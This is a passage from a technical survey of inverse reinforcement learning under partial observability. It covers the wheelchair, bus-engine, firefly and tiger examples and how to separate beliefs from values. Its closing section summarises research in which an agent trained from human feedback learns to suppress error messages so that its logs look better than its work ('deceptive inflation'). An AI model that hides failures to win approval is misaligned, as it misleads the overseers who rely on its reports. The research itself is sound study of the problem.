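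The most probable weight vector alone doesn't show how uncertain the analyst should be, but the full posterior rarely has a convenient formula. Ramachandran and Amir sampled it with a random walk that visits weight vectors in proportion to their probability, but every new candidate requires solving the planning problem again. Bajgar and colleagues avoid this by putting the distribution on the action values, because they can then compute rewards without planning, by subtracting the discounted value of what comes next. Theirs is the first Bayesian IRL method to learn from raw pixels, but it is for MDPs.

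### A wheelchair that asks its user

Atrash and Pineau (2009) applied the Bayesian idea to a POMDP much earlier by keeping only a small sample of candidate rewards. Their paper, *A Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Approach for Customizing Human-Robot Interfaces*, studmies a robotic wheelchair that takes spoken commands. The hidden state is what the user wants, one of 25 intentions such as moving forward one metre, and the observations come from an unreliable speech recogniser. Before carrying out a command, the wheelchair can ask the user to repeat the phrase or ask one of three questions about a particular kind of command. How often it should ask depends on how much this user minds questions compared with wrong moves.

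The method works as follows:

1. Scale all rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and give each R(s, a) its own Beta distribution, a standard distribution for numbers in that range.
2. Draw 20 reward functions from these distributions and solve the POMDP for each.
3. At each step, ask the user or a human operator for the right action, carry it out, and update the belief.
4. For every candidate that would have chosen the same action, move the Beta distributions towards that candidate's rewards. The change is largest for the states that the belief considers most likely.
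5. Every 1,000 steps, replace the three least likely candidates with new draws.

Atrash and Pineau assume that whoever answers has the same belief as the wheelchair. They ask for an action instead of the true state because a person can easily say what the wheelchair should do, while the state of a dialogue is abstract. The fourth step is a rule of thumb, not Bayes' rule with a stated choice model like Boltzmann's. A candidate that disagrees with the user contributes nothing to the update, however badly it disagrees.

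Seven people gave the wheelchair spoken commands for 20 to 25 tasks each, 263 phrases in all. Because this was so little data, Atrash and Pineau treated the rewards for right and wrong actions as known and learned only the penalties for asking the general question, a specific question that fits the user's intention, and a specific question that doesn't. A POMDP with known rewards, rather than a person, supplied the right action at every step. The learner started from a noisy copy of those rewards.

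Atrash and Pineau measured success by counting how many of 1,000 simulated actions the learned models shared with the true one. Agreement improved over 50,000 steps, but all the reported counts lie between 80 and 160. They conclude that the system was learning, and attribute its weak performance to the small data set and an uninformative prior. No user would answer 50,000 questions, so their test did not show that the method works with a realistic number. They were also looking for any reward that produces the right behaviour, not for the user's own weights.

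### Mistakes or reasons nobody recorded

Economists derived the Boltzmann rule without assuming that people make mistakes. In dynamic discrete choice, they represent details that only the person sees as a private shock ε(a) added to the reward of each action. For example, the dispatcher who sends a repairer to site 2 may know that the repairer lives nearby. If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side) with scale 1/β, the person's choices follow the Boltzmann formula exactly.

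The two interpretations differ in how the user views the future. Ramachandran and Amir use ordinary action values, so their user makes errors now but evaluates actions as if all later choices will be perfect. A person who expects new shocks tomorrow knows that having options is valuable, because one of them may turn out to suit the day. The value of a belief is then not the highest action value but a "soft" maximum:

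V_w(b) = (1/β) log Σₐ exp(β Q_w(b, a))

With β = 0.2, a choice between two options that are each worth 0 on average is worth 3.5 points. In the tiger problem this makes listening more attractive, since opening a door ends the task. If the user can open the right-hand door or walk away after the second sound, the person with w_T = 0.1 switches from preferring opening by 1 point to preferring listening by 0.4. The posterior after one opening hardly changes, because opening becomes less likely for both candidates. But the same weights can imply a different best action, so an analyst who reports weights should say which version produced them.

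Economists also have a way to handle the follow-up plan's dependence on the unknown weights. In a two-step method that Hotz and Miller published in 1993, the analyst first estimates from the record how often people choose each action in each situation, and uses these frequencies as the follow-up plan. When rewards are a weighted sum of features, the analyst then calculates the feature expectations once, along with a correction for the shocks. This makes the action values linear in the weights, and no further planning is necessary. The estimates are less precise, however, because the frequencies are noisy. The method suits the tiger problem, where the same few beliefs recur. In the repair problem the same belief may never occur twice, so the analyst would have to group similar beliefs.

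### Learning the hidden dynamics and the reward

Chang, Garcia and colleagues (2020), in *Structural Estimation of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, brought dynamic discrete choice to POMDPs and dropped the assumption that the analyst knows T and O. In their model, neither the decision-maker nor the analyst sees the state. Both see the observations and actions, but only the decision-maker sees the shocks, which affect rewards and not what happens next.

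Chang and colleagues prove that the belief and the latest observation are still enough for choosing actions when rewards include private shocks. The action values therefore follow the usual recursion over beliefs, except that V_w is now the soft maximum above. This recursion, the soft Bellman equation, has exactly one solution because applying it to any two guesses at Q multiplies the distance between them by at most γ. Repeated application therefore converges to that solution from any starting point. With Gumbel shocks, the choices follow the Boltzmann rule. Chang and colleagues fix the scale of the shocks at 1, which means β = 1 in the notation here, and so measure all rewards relative to the size of the shocks.

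The log-likelihood of a record is a sum of two parts, one for the observations and one for the actions. The first part depends only on the dynamics, so the estimation has two stages:

1. For a guess at T and O, use Bayes' rule to calculate the beliefs along each record, and from these the probability of each observation that followed. Choose the T and O that make the observations most probable.
2. Keep those dynamics and beliefs fixed. Guess the reward parameters w, solve the soft Bellman equation, calculate the slope of the log-likelihood of the actions, and take a small step uphill. Repeat until the slope is nearly zero.

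The record doesn't include the decision-maker's beliefs, so the analyst has to assume that the decision-maker calculates them with the same T and O. This assumption is false if the decision-maker has a wrong model of the world.

If the steps are short enough, the smallest squared slope found in K steps of the second stage is at most a constant divided by K. Halving the slope may therefore take four times as many steps. This guarantees only that the search approaches a point where the slope is zero. The likelihood can have several peaks, so that point may not be the best one, and it makes sense to start the search from several guesses. If the follow-up plans were fixed and the reward were a weighted sum of features, the likelihood of the actions could not have separate peaks of different heights.

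Errors in the first stage also affect the second through the beliefs. Zolnouri and Cayci prove that the average belief error stays bounded in proportion to the error in the dynamics if the hidden state changes unpredictably enough for old errors to fade. This condition is sufficient but strict. It fails in the tiger problem, where listening doesn't move the tiger, so an early belief error need not fade by itself.

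### Replacing bus engines

Chang and colleagues tested their method on the problem of when to replace a city bus's engine, which John Rust made famous in 1987. The engine is in either a good or a bad state, which nobody sees directly. Each month the manager observes the mileage and either pays for maintenance or replaces the engine. Maintenance costs rise with cumulative mileage, at a different rate in each state.

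They first simulated 3,000 buses for 100 months each, so that they knew the true dynamics and costs. The method recovered the dynamics to within 0.006 and the costs to within 0.012. A model that treated mileage as the whole state fitted the same data much worse, with a log-likelihood of −301,750 against −262,973.

The real data came from Rust's records of buses with 1975 GMC engines. One month's mileage helped predict the next month's, which suggests a hidden condition that persists. The POMDP reached a log-likelihood of −3,819, compared with −4,495 for Rust's fully observed model. Chang and colleagues call this a 17.7% improvement, which is the gap of 676 divided by the POMDP's figure; dividing by the figure for Rust's model gives 15%. The gap is easier to interpret than either percentage, because the POMDP has 11 parameters to Rust's 6, and five extra parameters would not normally raise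 the log-likelihood by anything close to 676 by chance.

However, this total covers the mileage as well as the manager's decisions. Engine replacements are rare, while mileage is recorded every month, so most of the gain probably comes from predicting how far the buses drove. The gain is strong evidence for a hidden state but weaker evidence that the estimated costs match the manager's priorities.

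The costs differ in a plausible way. Rust's model has a single maintenance cost parameter of 1.2 for all engines. The POMDP splits it into 0.3 for good engines and 1.3 for bad ones, with standard errors of 0.3 and 0.2. In 1985 dollars, an engine with 300,000 miles costs about $28 a month to maintain in good condition and $120 in bad condition. Buses with engines in the bad state also drove fewer miles. An analyst who ignored the hidden state would conclude that the manager expected every engine of a given mileage to cost nearly as much as a bad one.

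### What the analyst must already know

Even unlimited data of this kind would not determine every part of the model. Chang and colleagues prove that it does determine the hidden dynamics and the rewards of all other actions if the analyst already knows:

- the initial belief;
- the number of hidden states;
- the discount γ;
- the distribution of the shocks;
- the reward of one reference action in every state.

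Given the shock distribution, the analyst can convert choice frequencies into differences in value. If a user at the two doors opens 11% of the time and listens 89% of the time, and β is 0.2, then log(0.11/0.89)/0.2 ≈ −10.5, so opening is worth about 10.5 points less than listening. Frequencies determine only these differences, because adding the same amount to the value of every action doesn't change the user's choices. To find the values themselves, the analyst needs to know the reference action's rewards. The soft Bellman equation then gives that action's value at every belief, and the differences give the values of the other actions. Subtracting the discounted future value from each action's value leaves its immediate reward. This reward is an average over the hidden states, so the analyst needs a range of beliefs to work out the reward in each state.

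The initial belief matters least, since its influence fades as observations accumulate. In the simulation, eight months of data brought the estimated dynamics within 0.1 of the truth without the initial belief. The number of states is harder to choose. Chang and colleagues suggest using expert knowledge or trying several numbers to see which fits best, and leave open whether it could be inferred from the data.

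Their proof that the dynamics are unique also seems to require records with several different initial beliefs, because a single initial belief reveals only an average over the states. In the tiger problem, where every episode starts at 0.5, an analyst who had to learn the dynamics could swap the names of the two states throughout the model without changing any prediction. This particular ambiguity is harmless, and the simulated buses avoid it because each starts with its own random belief.

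In the tiger problem, walking away is an easy choice of reference action because its reward is zero by definition, but the repair problem has no obvious candidate. Sending nobody out saves the wages but risks penalties at all three sites, and the weights on those penalties are what the analyst wants to learn. Rawat and Rust mention the main alternative, which is to assume that the reward has a known form with only a few unknown parameters. The reward in the repair problem has such a form, with five unknown weights. The analyst then doesn't need to know the reward of any single action, but does need to know that the dispatcher cares only about the three penalties and two wages.

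## When the user and the planner believe different things

Every estimate so far assumes that the analyst knows what the user believed when they chose. In the two-door example, the user and the planner both assigned a probability of 0.85 to the tiger being on the left. But an action depends on both weights and beliefs, so the user and the planner could disagree in the same way if they had the same weights but different beliefs.

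Suppose the user has the planner's weights but believes with probability p that the tiger is on the left. Opening the right-hand door is then worth 10p − 100(1 − p), or 110p − 100. The planner's fixed plan of listening once more, then opening or walking away, is worth −1 + 8.5p − 15(1 − p), or 23.5p − 16. The two values are equal when p is about 0.971. So a user who has the planner's weights and is 97% sure of the tiger's location acts exactly like a user who is 85% sure and thinks the tiger is only 18% as bad.

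A user can easily become that sure. If the planner has heard one sound from the left, a user who has heard two has a belief of 0.970, just short of the threshold, and a user who has heard three has a belief of 0.995. A user who has heard only one sound, but thinks that listening is right about 99% of the time instead of 85%, would also open the door at once.

### Why choices alone don't settle it

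Economists have known about this problem since the early days of decision theory. Tsakas (2023) gives its general form in *Belief identification by proxy*. Suppose a person has belief b(s) and their utility for outcomes can depend on the state s. We can replace b with any other belief b̃ that gives every state positive probability, and multiply the utilities in each state by b(s)/b̃(s). The products of probability and utility stay the same, so all the person's choices do too.

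Tsakas gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed but may recover. She is indifferent about paying $10,000 for insurance that pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money is worth the same to her in both cases, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovery. But if money would be worth twice as much to her if he recovered, she must think the chance is 82%.

In the tiger problem, a user who is 97.1% sure and has the planner's weights can be redescribed as someone who is 85% sure and whose rewards depend on where the tiger is. Gold is then worth 11.4 behind the right-hand door and 1.9 behind the left. The penalty for the tiger is 19.3 behind the right-hand door and 114 behind the left, and even the penalty for listening depends on the tiger's location. The problem's three features rule this out because they treat both doors alike. A short list of features therefore limits how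 far different values can explain choices that come from different beliefs. It doesn't prevent the confusion for a single choice, because values of 11.4 for the gold and 19.3 for the tiger, whichever door they are behind, also make opening and listening equally good for someone who is 85% sure.

A long record of the same task may not help either. The user in an earlier example always listened once and then opened the door opposite the sound. If that user knows that listening is right 85% of the time, their penalty for opening the tiger's door can be at most 11 times their penalty for listening. But a user with the planner's weights, which make the first penalty 100 times the second, would follow the same policy if they believed listening was right 99.5% of the time. An analyst who assumed that the user knew the true accuracy could watch thousands of episodes and only become more confident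 in the wrong weights.

Rawat and Rust consider problems in which the person sees the state. With two states and three actions, they count 17 unknowns for the discount, the rewards and the person's beliefs about what each action does, but the choice probabilities supply only four independent numbers. Economists often fill part of this gap by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Chang and colleagues' theorem about what unlimited data can determine depends on the same assumption.

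A learner that ignores beliefs altogether also can't account for choices that depend on earlier observations. After a sound from the left, a user might open the door one time and listen again another time because the earlier sounds were different. Zolnouri and Cayci point out that a reward model based only on the latest observation can't distinguish these histories.

### A path drawn with hindsight

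The search robot simulated by Kraske and colleagues shows how large the error can be. In the first case described earlier, the robot eventually finds the missing person in a corner of the grid. The user, who can now see where the person was, asks why the robot didn't go straight up to the marked cell and from there to the corner.

If the user shared the robot's initial belief that the missing person was equally likely to be in any cell, the marked cell would have to be worth at least 0.67 times as much as finding the person for its value to explain the drawn path. Taken literally, a ratio of 0.67 would mean that one and a half visits to a marked cell matter as much to the user as finding the person. In the model, the ratio is 0.006. The 0.67 figure is calculated from the published table, and Kraske and colleagues make no such claim about the user.

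Hindsight explains the disagreement much better, without any change in the weights. The published totals for the two routes fit a grid of 25 cells and a discount of 0.95 per step. With those settings, the user's path would pass the marked cell after four moves and reach the person after eight, while the robot's would take 12 moves and miss the cell. A user who knows where the person is doesn't have to choose between reaching them quickly and visiting the marked cell, because the cell is on one of the shortest routes.

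The user would only have to be about 78% sure that the person is in that corner for the drawn path to beat the robot's policy under the planner's own weights. This assumes that the simulated run is typical of what the robot does when the person is there, and that the user divides the remaining probability equally among the other cells.

The calculation also treats the user's path as a fixed list of moves. Kraske and colleagues acknowledge that this is a substantial assumption, since people respond to what they see along the way. A searcher who turned aside after noticing signs of the person would find that person more often than the calculation assumes, so the marked cell probably wouldn't have to be worth as much, even without hindsight. An analyst using objections like this one should at least record when the user made them and what the user could see at the time.

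### Inverse rational control

Neuroscientists have the same problem with animals, which often seem to perform badly in experiments. An animal might care about something other than the experimenter's reward, such as saving effort, or it might misjudge how the task works. Inverse rational control estimates what the animal values and how it thinks the task works together, assuming that the animal chooses well according to its own model of the world, which may be wrong.

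*Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) developed the method for tasks with few states and actions. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow, 2019) extended it to continuous movement, and Kwon and colleagues published a fuller version under the same title in 2020.

Let θ stand for everything the analyst wants to learn about the agent: its reward weights w, and the dynamics and sensory noise that it assumes. The analyst knows how the task really works and records the true states and the agent's actions, but can't see what the agent observed or believed. The 2020 version has these steps:

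1. Train one neural network to choose good actions for every θ in a chosen family. The network takes the agent's belief and θ as inputs, and each training episode uses a new, randomly drawn θ. A second network learns the action values in the same way.
2. Guess a value of θ for the agent under study.
3. Draw 50 samples of the observations that the agent might have made, and calculate the beliefs that would have followed from each.
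4. Score θ by how probable it makes these observations and the recorded actions, and change θ slightly to improve the score.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until θ stops changing.

The score adds up, over all time steps and samples,

log O_θ(o | s) + log π_θ(a | b)

where π_θ(a | b) is the probability that an agent with model θ takes action a at belief b. The first term depends on how noisy the agent takes its senses to be. The second is high when the recorded actions make sense given the sampled beliefs, and it is the only term that involves the reward weights.

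Most methods in earlier sections solve a new planning problem for every guess at the weights. Here, nearly all the planning happens in step 1. Kwon and colleagues keep the beliefs manageable by representing each one as a normal distribution and updating it with an extended Kalman filter, a standard approximation to Bayes' rule.

The method was tested on a simulated version of a virtual reality task that animals perform. A "firefly" flashes briefly on the ground, and the agent has to steer to that spot and stop. The agent can estimate its speed from the moving texture of the ground, but it has no landmarks, so it must keep track of its own position. With 500 trajectories of about 5 to 15 steps each, the estimates closely matched the simulated agent's true parameters. With less data, the likelihood surface was rougher and its peak was further from the true values. Animals repeat the task hundreds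 of times, so 500 trajectories is a realistic amount of data.

In the 2019 tests, Daptardar and colleagues also calculated 95% confidence intervals, which contained nearly all the true values in a one-dimensional version of the task. In the two-dimensional version, the estimated beliefs closely followed the agent's own, including its uncertainty about where the firefly was.

However, the parameters listed for those tests are how strongly the agent's controls move it and how much random noise affects its movement. These are beliefs about the dynamics, so recovering them doesn't show that the method can separate beliefs from reward weights. Daptardar and colleagues say that estimating both is ill-posed in general and becomes solvable only if the model is sufficiently constrained.

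The firefly task has one advantage over the tiger problem because the target appears at a different distance each time. An agent that overestimates its own speed should stop short of every firefly, and by more when the firefly is further away. An agent that dislikes effort should go all the way to near fireflies and ignore distant ones. With a single distance, these two agents would be harder to tell apart.

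Wu and colleagues estimated costs and beliefs together, and their results include an example of confusion between the two. Their simulated animal looks for food in two boxes. Food appears and disappears at random, and the colour of each box is an unreliable sign of whether it contains food. The animal is wrong about the rates. For instance, it thinks food appears in the first box with probability 0.2 per time step, when the true probability is 0.15. Opening a box costs it 0.3 times the value of the food.

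After 5,000 time steps, the estimates were close to the animal's true parameters, but Wu and colleagues report that the errors offset one another. The estimated animal expected food to appear more often and disappear less often than the original did, which should have made it open the boxes more often, but its higher estimated cost of opening a box cancelled this out. When Wu and colleagues simulated an animal with the estimated parameters, it chose each action about as often as the original and spent about as long in each place. A good match in behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a method has correctly separated the effects of beliefs from those of costs.

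All these tests also use simulated agents from the same family of models that the method searches. A real animal or dispatcher may not fit any model in that family.

### People who misjudge a robot

A user can also be wrong about what a machine can do. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, describe a robot vacuum cleaner that can get stuck on hardwood floors, so it avoids the living room. An owner who doesn't know this might give it a low rating. A learner that assumed the owner understood the robot would attribute the rating to the owner's preferences.

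Gong and Zhang's method, GeReL, uses such ratings to estimate both the user's reward weights and the transition probabilities the user believes in. Everyone can see the state here, unlike in the POMDPs elsewhere in this account, and the learner is uncertain about the user's beliefs. The method assumes that the user works out how the robot ought to act, given their own weights and beliefs, and rates each demonstration by how well it matches. The expected rating is the highest possible rating multiplied by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the user's imagined policy gives to the robot's actions. If the highest rating is 10 and a demonstration has two actions, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the expected rating is 10 × √(0.9 × 0.4) = 6. GeReL starts with separate priors over the weights and transition probabilities and adjusts both to fit the ratings.

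In a simulated test on a 7 × 7 grid, one corner had a reward and another a penalty. The simulated user believed either that the robot's "up" and "down" actions were swapped or that all four directions were mixed up. The numbers below are distances between the learned and true rewards, so lower is better.

| Method | Up and down swapped | All directions mixed up |
|---|---|---|
| GeReL | 12.17 | 12.61 |
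| Earlier joint method, adapted to ratings | 16.43 | 17.62 |
| GeReL with the true dynamics assumed | 26.72 | 23.96 |
| Maximum entropy IRL with the true dynamics assumed | 23.32 | 28.02 |

When the user believed up and down were swapped, the two methods that assumed the user was correct learned roughly the opposite of the true rewards. This makes sense because such a user gives high ratings to actions that move the robot away from where the user wants it to go.

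Gong and Zhang then ran a study with people recruited online, who watched a robot fetch coffee in various kinds of weather. The robot could carry an umbrella to stay dry, but might then spill the coffee. One group saw a humanoid robot and the other a robot on wheels, with 12 valid participants in each. In the simulation, the humanoid was less likely to spill while using an umbrella. Before seeing any demonstrations, participants answered two questions on a five-point scale:

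| Question | Wheeled robot | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| How much more likely is a spill with an umbrella? | 2.92 | 3.58 |
| How much do you care about the robot getting wet? | 2.83 | 3.67 |

People wrongly expected the humanoid to spill more, and they also cared more about keeping it dry. GeReL correctly inferred the direction of both differences from ratings of seven demonstrations. The version that assumed people's beliefs were correct inferred instead that they cared more about keeping the wheeled robot dry.

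The study shows that a robot's appearance can affect beliefs and preferences at the same time, which is the hardest case for a method that accounts for only one of them. The evidence for GeReL itself is weaker, because there were only 24 participants, the difference in beliefs was barely significant (p = 0.047), and the comparison tests only which group had the higher value. Gong and Zhang also acknowledge that learning the transition probabilities makes it even harder to find a unique answer, so the result depends partly on the priors. They checked the method by asking people two direct questions, which took much less work than the inference.

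### One reward for expectations and preferences

Gong and Zhang, in *Explicable Policy Search* (2022), no longer try to separate beliefs from preferences. They want a machine that performs well and also behaves roughly as its user expects. It maximises its ordinary reward plus a bonus for choosing trajectories that the user would have considered likely. To calculate the bonus, the machine needs to know two things about the user: T_user, the transition probabilities they believe in, and π_user, the policy they expect. Gong and Zhang show that a single function is enough:

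u = log T_user(s′ | s, a) + log π_user(a | s)

The surrogate reward, u, is learned by showing people pairs of short clips and asking which one they would have expected more.

The sum is easier to learn than its parts, but the parts can't be recovered from it. Suppose one user thinks a car is 90% likely to brake, but that braking has only a 10% chance of stopping it in time. Another thinks the car is 10% likely to brake, and that braking has a 90% chance of stopping it in time. For both users, the surrogate reward for braking and stopping in time is log 0.09. The expected policy also depends on both the user's weights and their beliefs. The surrogate reward is therefore useful for deciding how the machine should act, but it would be a misleading estimate of what the user values.

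In simulated navigation tasks, the approach followed a user's mistaken expectations only when doing so did little harm. One simulated user expected a robot to take a sandy route because they thought it would slip on ice. The robot took the sandy route when crossing sand was only slightly worse than crossing ice, but took the icy route when it was likely to get stuck in the sand.

Gong and Zhang also tested the approach with a simulated car on a sleety day, when braking works badly. Of 14 participants, 12 expected the car to slow down effectively anyway. Eleven new participants then rated three versions of the car from 1 to 10 on how it reacted when the car in front suddenly slowed down:

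| What the car learned from | What it did | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward and surrogate reward | Braked, then changed lane | 7.6 |
| People's expectations only | Braked and came dangerously close | 5.9 |
| Ordinary reward only | Changed lane at once | 5.0 |

The ordinary reward was based on how important participants had said various aspects of driving were to them, and under it the best action was to change lane at once. Raters gave that action a low rating, and Gong and Zhang conclude that people had a mistaken belief about braking. But the participants whose answers set the reward had also rated staying in lane as the second most important of the four factors mentioned, after the distance to the car in front. The ratings could also be explained if the raters felt the same way and the reward understated how much they disliked sudden lane changes. We can't tell from the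 ratings which explanation is right, although the separate question about braking makes the mistaken belief plausible.

### Telling a belief from a value

To separate the two explanations, an analyst needs a situation in which they predict different behaviour. Consider two users who open the right-hand door after one sound. The first has the planner's weights but believes that listening is right 99.5% of the time. The second knows that the true figure is 85% but cares a tenth as much about the tiger (w_T = 0.1). If listening is again followed by the planner's fixed plan, three tests would tell them apart:

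| Test | Overconfident user | User who hardly minds the tiger |
|---|---|---|
| Tell them that the probability is 0.85, without a sound | Listens | Opens the door |
| Play a sound, and ask them to choose by the planner's stated rewards | Opens the door | Listens |
| After a sound, offer to reveal where the tiger is | Pays up to 0.55 points | Pays up to 3 points |

The first test replaces the user's belief with a known one. Tsakas reviews several such proposals from economics, in which people say what they would choose if each state had a specified probability. The weakness of these proposals is that the choices are hypothetical.

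The second test fixes the rewards, so any remaining difference from the planner must come from beliefs or mistakes. Rawat and Rust give a natural example from professional tennis. A server wants to win the game, so researchers treated the reward as 1 for winning it and 0 for losing. They then used the players' choices of where to serve to estimate how the players thought each direction affected their chances. An analyst can use beliefs estimated this way in another task where the person's rewards are unknown, provided the beliefs carry over. A general belief about how reliable a sensor is probably would carry over, but a dispatcher's hunch about one customer wouldn't.

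The third test relies on information being worth little to someone who already feels sure. The overconfident user thinks that opening the door is worth 9.45 points and that knowing the tiger's position would raise this to 10. The other user thinks opening is worth only 7, so they would gain more from knowing the position. Observing how people gather information is therefore useful even when the information is free. A dispatcher who phones a customer before objecting is presumably unsure about the fault, while one who objects immediately either feels sure or cares little about being wrong.

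The analyst can also give the person information and see how their choices change. Tsakas considers Lu's 2019 method of this kind very promising, but notes that it may need a lot of data because it uses choice frequencies under different information.

Asking "How sure are you?" takes much less effort. The usual way to check the answer is to offer the person bets on the outcome, but this fails when the person has a stake in it, as the woman with the paralysed husband does. Tsakas's solution is to ask instead about a proxy, something related to the outcome that doesn't matter to the person once the outcome is known.

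In the example, the husband has a 50% chance of receiving an experimental drug and otherwise gets a placebo. If he recovers, his wife won't care which he received. The analyst can therefore offer her some bets on the drug that count only if he recovers, and others that count only if he doesn't. Each bet involves only one state of his health, so her choices don't depend on how his health affects the value she places on money.

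Suppose these bets show that she would give a 60% chance that he had the drug if he recovered, and 40% if he didn't. Since the overall chance of the drug is 50%, she must give recovery a probability x that satisfies 0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.5, so x is 0.5. By Bayes' rule, she gives him a 60% chance of recovery with the drug and 40% without it. The method still assumes that she cares whether he had the drug only because it affects his recovery, and not, for instance, because of its side effects. But this is easier to defend than assuming that she values money equally whether or not her husband recovers.

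Sometimes a user's response to experience distinguishes the explanations without a special test. A user who listens once before opening a door in each of ten episodes has an 80% chance of meeting the tiger at least once. The overconfident user would have put this chance at 5%, and should start to listen more after meeting the tiger a few times. The user who hardly minds the tiger has no reason to change. If the weights are stable, a change in behaviour after bad outcomes therefore points to a mistaken belief. Most methods can't use this evidence because they assume the user follows one fixed policy throughout the record. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops that assumption and infers rewards from a person who is still learning.

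Other recent work on joint inference differs mainly in what it takes as known. *AutoToM* (2025) builds on Bayesian inverse planning, which calculates the probability of each combination of beliefs and goals from a person's actions, and uses a POMDP when that person sees only part of the state. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) starts with a known model of the person's beliefs and studies when their feedback determines what they value. Because behaviour only partly determines an agent's model of the world, *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) works out which actions remain possible in a new situation. *MA-UITD* (2026) first estimates the beliefs of several interacting agents from their behaviour, then holds those beliefs fixed while it estimates their rewards. Errors in the estimated beliefs can therefore carry over into the rewards,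 and the paper lists inferring both together as future work.

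## Errors that more data does not remove

A longer record of choices reduces some errors in the estimated weights but not others. Suppose an analyst is watching a user at the two doors. The user hears one sound from the left and must then open the right-hand door or walk away. The user has the planner's weights and a β of 0.2, which the analyst has already measured. Opening the door is worth −6.5 points to this user, so they open it about 21% of the time.

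The analyst can estimate the −6.5 from that frequency. The estimate will typically be off by about 1.2 points after 100 choices and 0.12 points after 10,000. This is sampling error, which more data of the same kind removes.

Ambiguity remains even with unlimited data on the same choices, because several sets of weights fit equally well. These choices establish only that 8.5 w_G − 15 w_T = −6.5. The true weights, w_G = w_T = 1, satisfy this equation, but so do w_G = 0 and w_T = 0.43. Observing a different choice might resolve the ambiguity. If the user also chooses after two sounds from the left, the analyst learns that 9.7 w_G − 3 w_T = 6.7, and only the true weights satisfy both equations.

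Misspecification is a false assumption in the model that links the user's reward to their behaviour. Suppose the analyst knows that w_G is 1 but thinks the sounds are right only 75% of the time. The first equation then becomes 7.5 − 25 w_T = −6.5, which gives w_T = 0.56. The sampling error of this estimate is about 0.05 after 100 choices and 0.005 after 10,000. More data therefore makes the analyst more confident in a tiger weight that is about half the true one.

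### Changes to the reward that leave behaviour alone

Some ambiguity does not affect what anyone should do. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) describes a person who can buy a gym membership (reward −1), then exercise (−16), then enjoy the benefits (30). The person can also go home before or after buying, for a reward of 0. Without discounting, the total reward is 13 for buying and exercising, −1 for buying and going home, and 0 for going home at once.

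Potential shaping assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′. If being a member has a potential of 10 and every other state has 0, buying earns 9 instead of −1, exercising earns −26 instead of −16, and going home as a member earns −10 instead of 0. The three totals are still 13, −1 and 0. Under the new reward, the person seems to like buying memberships and dislike exercise more than they do, but the best plan is the same.

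The totals stay the same because the added terms cancel. Over h steps, they sum to

γʰΦ(s_h) − Φ(s₀)

The second term is the same whatever the user does. The first term is zero if the task ends in a state with zero potential, and fades through discounting if the task never ends. A Boltzmann-rational user's choices don't change either, because every action's value shifts by the same amount. The argument also works when the state is hidden, since the terms cancel along every path the state might take.

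Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a general test for whether ambiguity matters. Let M(R) be the behaviour that a model of the user predicts for a reward R, and let N(R) be whatever the analyst wants to calculate from R. If M(R₁) = M(R₂), no amount of behavioural data is enough to distinguish the two rewards. This ambiguity is harmless if N(R₁) = N(R₂) whenever M(R₁) = M(R₂). The ambiguity due to shaping is harmless when N(R) is the best plan, but not when N(R) is how much the user values each outcome, so data that suffice for planning may not suffice for an explanation.

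Their results concern people's actions, in the form of a complete policy, and cover users who always act optimally, Boltzmann-rational users and users who maximise causal entropy. For all three, the ambiguity is harmless if the analyst uses the learned reward in the environment where the user acted, but it can cause errors in a new one. For example, suppose a repairer fixes a fault 90% of the time. A reward of 100 for a successful repair is then worth 90 on average, the same as a reward of 90 for any visit. If harder faults reduce the success rate to 50%, the first reward is worth only 50 on average, while the second is still worth 90.

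A short list of features removes much of this ambiguity. In the tiger problem, walking away always earns zero, and any nonzero potential would change that. The repair problem has weights only for penalties and wages, so the learner can't assign a reward to visits.

### People who see only part of what happened

A disagreement with a planner is a choice of action, but it is also a comparison between two plans, so research on comparisons is relevant too. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare examples of behaviour and a system learns a reward from their choices. The usual model assumes that people see everything that happened. Lang and colleagues instead assume that a person sees only a log and forms a belief b(path | log) about the sequence of states behind it. The person judges the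 log by its expected return,

Ḡ(log) = Σ b(path | log) G(path)

where G(path) is the total reward along a path, and chooses between two logs by the Boltzmann rule.

In one example, a software agent installs a graphics driver, which earns 1, and can then try to install a second package, CUDA. The attempt succeeds half the time. Success earns 10 and failure earns −5. The agent can also suppress error messages, but a hidden failure earns −6 because the person dislikes having failures hidden. If the log shows only the driver installation, the person can't tell whether the agent stopped there or hid a failure, and gives each possibility a probability of 0.5.

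| Plan after installing the driver | True value | Value judged from the log |
|---|---|---|
| Install CUDA and show any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide any errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 |

When the hidden installation fails, the true return is −5, but the person reading the log thinks returns of −5 and 1 are equally likely, so they judge it to be worth −2. A learner that treats the person as fully informed therefore concludes that hiding errors is best, and more comparisons only strengthen this conclusion. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the agent makes its behaviour look better than it is. Here it happens whenever the person thinks the probability of a hidden failure is below 5/6, since above that the silent log looks worse than an admitted failure.

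Suspicion can cause the opposite problem. If the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, the best plan is to stop after the driver, which is worth 1. But a person who thinks a hidden failure has a probability of 0.9 judges that log to be worth −4.4. The learner then ranks an open attempt higher, though it is worth −2.5, because it shows that the agent is hiding nothing. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. They prove that, when each state always produces the same observation, a policy that wrongly looks better than the optimal one must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

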